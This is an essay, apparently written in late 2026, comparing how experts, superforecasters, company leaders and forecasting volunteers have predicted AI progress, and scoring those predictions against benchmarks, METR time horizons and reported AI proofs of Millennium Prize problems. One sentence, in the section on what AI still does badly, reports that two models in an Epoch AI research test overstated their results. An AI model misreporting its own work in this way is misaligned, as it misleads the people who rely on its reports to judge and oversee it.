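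### Who names early dates in 2025 and 2026

LEAP asked experts and superforecasters about AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

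Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave these dates for when they expected that to happen, assuming it does. The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach such agreement before 2100.

Treating the experts' two medians as one person's answers gives a rough correction. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057. This date is for agreement, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and then ten years of argument about whether it counts should answer 2050.

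LEAP has misreported answers to this kind of question before. Its first report said that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of panelists would later pick "rapid" as the closest description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording. The 2026 question does ask for a probability, but it still asks about what the panel will say.

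By this measure, superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, the reverse of the order in the 2022 tournament. The milestones differ, so a three-year difference means little, but the 14-year gap has disappeared. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, but it does report when each group expects AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

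Profession seems to matter little within the panel. In 2025 LEAP compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on each question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists would have counted as "others" in AI Impacts' 2015 comparison, but their forecasts resembled the computer scientists'. However, LEAP didn't separate people who work on AGI from the rest. Only 20 of its 76 industry members worked for five leading AI companies, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

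The large gap in LEAP's data was between the panel and the people who run those companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. These dates are about 15 to 24 years earlier than the panel's 2050.

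The company leaders resemble the earlier AGI researchers in some ways. They work directly on general AI, and someone who thought it was a century away would be unlikely to start a company to build it. They also know things that outsiders don't, because they see their models first. As in 2015, either selection or knowledge could explain their early dates. But the leaders also have a commercial reason to give early dates, since the prospect of AGI helps attract investors and staff. Publication bias also affects only their side of the comparison, because journalists choose which leaders to quote, while the panel answers questionnaires.

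People who volunteer for AI forecasting more closely resemble the AGI researchers and futurists of 2015. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median HLMI date of 2030 for participants in its forecasting survey for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these participants, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, nearly 2,000 forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 as of February 2026. 80,000 Hours considers the definition of AGI used in those forecasts flawed.

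The early dates come mostly from people who sought out the subject, whatever their job, as Walsh's readers had done. The later dates come mostly from people recruited by survey teams for their publications, standing or forecasting record. This pattern could arise because people who expect AI soon are more likely to seek out the subject, or because people who follow AI closely notice progress sooner.

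The gap between the groups may have grown since LEAP's spring survey. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. This milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, is narrower than LEAP's AGI and should come earlier, but hardly two decades earlier. LEAP's panel may also now expect AGI sooner than 2050, the date it gave in May. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, and AI authors' forecasts once moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Part of the difference may therefore come from developments in the six months between the two forecasts.

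## What AI progress up to December 2026 says about each group's dates

Nobody can yet score the four groups' median dates for predictions made since 2000, because the earliest, the futurists' 2031, is more than four years away. So far, the only evidence comes from individual predictions whose dates have passed and from forecasts of smaller steps toward human-level AI.

### Predictions that have already failed

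One group's median prediction from before 2000 has failed. The AI researchers' median was 1988, so at least four of those seven researchers must have named that year or an earlier one. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, so all six had failed by 2010. The 63 researchers who answered Donald Michie's 1972 survey were more cautious. Their median was 50 years, a date that passed in 2022, though the survey seems to have offered no options between 20 and 50 years.

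Among the newer predictions, at most half of the dates in any group can have passed. For example, the seventh-earliest of the 13 AGI researchers' dates is 2033, so at most six of their dates can have passed.

We would learn little about which group is right from counting these failures, because until human-level AI exists, a prediction can fail only by being too early. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person says AI is 10 years away, another says 20 and a third says 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones, although each person made three. AI Impacts used an example like this to criticise Armstrong and Sotala, who had noticed that failed predictions resembled the whole collection and inferred that newer ones were probably just as flawed. AGI researchers predicted earlier dates than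 other AI researchers, so more of their predictions should fail first, whichever group is right.

### Forecasts about mathematics

Forecasts of smaller steps are a fairer test because they can prove too early or too late. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

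OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an internal AI system's proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof on 21 November.

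The second result surprised forecasters too. LEAP's superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

These results don't favour any of LEAP's groups, because all of them gave much the same probabilities. Some of the low forecasts also reflected the Clay Institute's prize rules rather than AI's abilities. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many panelists with low forecasts thought this almost ruled out a solution by 2027 or even 2030.

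Forecasts varied far more among the experts than between the groups. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed the remark. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a different company solved it 20 months after his remark.

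This is weak evidence that people close to the work can know something outsiders don't. But OpenAI's own staff were surprised. The company set its system to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

AI authors had predicted much too late a date for the same milestone. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind by 2050. In the 2016 survey, AI authors expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could do so by about 2023. But they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could by then.

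### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a clearer comparison between groups. Superforecasters and AI experts predicted how well AI would do by mid-2025 on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also made predictions about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025 the tournament's organisers calculated the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

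| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but on all four questions the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the people chosen for their forecasting accuracy. The experts were closer to the field and had also predicted an earlier date for advanced AI.

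We would expect that result if the experts knew more, but also if they were only more optimistic, because anyone who expects fast progress scores well when progress is fast. We can't tell from the four questions which explanation is right. The questions also aren't independent tests, since a general improvement in language models raises all the scores together.

### Forecasts about software tasks

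METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

LEAP's forecasts for eight-hour tasks, with medians from 2028 (superforecasters) to 2037 (the public), were for an 80% success rate. In the same survey, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview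 of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for December and less than half an hour below the other two groups'.

The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months from April to December. This is close to the long-run pace. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. But the 80% horizon grew more than sevenfold in the nine months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the May result, doubling about every three months. All three groups seem to have expected a return to the slower trend.

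By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% success on a new and harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report. The 27 hours can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts, but there are two rough ways to estimate the matching figure at 80%. If the ratio between the two rates is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is

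27 × (25 / 137) ≈ 4.9 hours.

If the 80% horizon has instead doubled every 3.6 months since 8 May, it is

3.1 × 2^(6.4 / 3.6) ≈ 10.6 hours.

LEAP's eight-hour mark lies between these two estimates. Even if the lower estimate is right, AI would reach the mark around February 2027 at the current pace. That is earlier than every group's median, the closest being the superforecasters' median of 2028.

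Time horizons are imprecise, partly because METR has to estimate how long people need for the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the lower estimate is 2.3 times too high, the eight-hour date moves to about June 2027, still before 2028. So the result depends much more on whether the trend continues than on the exact horizon today.

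Forecasters can also overreact to a single measurement. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

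### What AI still does badly

Human-level AI, in the 2015 comparison's sense, has not arrived, because current systems still can't do much of the intellectual work that people do. METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

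Epoch AI found a similar weakness in October 2026, when it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

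Part of the reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. This is easy when a program can check a proof or run code. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because its value may take years to become clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

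Real work may also be harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that AI is also improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If both were improving at the same rate, the gap would hardly matter to a forecast for the 2030s, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace.

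These weaknesses put the earliest current predictions at risk. Dario Amodei's, for 2026 or 2027, has about a year left.

### Whether later dates would have been more accurate

AI Impacts suspected selection bias in researchers' predictions, and correcting for it would move those predictions later. For instance, if selection caused the whole gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, the AGI researchers' median would move from 2033 to 2051.

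A correction like this would mostly have made forecasts of the milestones so far worse. The AI authors' date for solving a famous mathematical problem was 24 years too late, and adding two decades would have made it 44 years too late. The forecasts about test scores and software tasks also erred mainly on the late side. AI Impacts proposed its correction only for human-level AI, but if researchers were generally too optimistic about AI, their forecasts for these smaller steps should have shown some of that optimism.

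It is too early to judge the dates for human-level AI. The AGI researchers' 2033 will be closer than the other AI researchers' 2051 if human-level AI arrives before 2042, the midpoint. LEAP's experts thought in spring 2026 that this was unlikely. A straight line between their 25% date of 2039 and their median of 2050 gives a 32% chance by 2042, and allowing for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100 that AGI exists lowers this to about 25%. But the Metaculus forecasters whose median is 2033 must think arrival before 2042 is more likely than not. The correction could still turn out to be right, though the evidence since 2015 has mostly gone against it.

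If the AGI researchers turn out to be right, selection may still have biased their dates. Suppose that well-informed people would on average have said 2060, that selection moved the AGI researchers' average to 2033, and that human-level AI arrives in 2035. The selection bias is then 27 years, but it happened to offset an error in the other direction. Without it, the AGI researchers' prediction would have been 25 years too late instead of two years too early.

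The AGI researchers may also have reached a good date without good reasons. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years ahead, although the field had changed a great deal. Someone who always says "20 years" would have named 2032 in 2012, whatever was happening in the field. AI Impacts points out that repeating the same waiting time doesn't prove carelessness, because some reasonable ways of estimating an unknown date give the same wait even after years have passed without AI. Still, many AGI researchers of that period could have been right about the date but wrong about how AI would get there. They were trying to combine hand-designed components for memory, reasoning and learning, whereas most recent progress has come from training very large neural networks.

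None of the forecasts scored here separates AGI researchers from other AI researchers, so the results don't establish whether the 13 AGI researchers understood something in 2012 that the 16 other AI researchers had missed. The results do show that people in general underestimated recent progress, and that in 2022 experts underestimated it less than superforecasters did.

Fast progress on milestones also doesn't necessarily mean that human-level AI is close. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047, three years before their date for solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Machines that do every task better than people must be able to solve such problems, so the mathematical milestone can't come after HLMI. AI reached that milestone in 2026, but that year's models couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.
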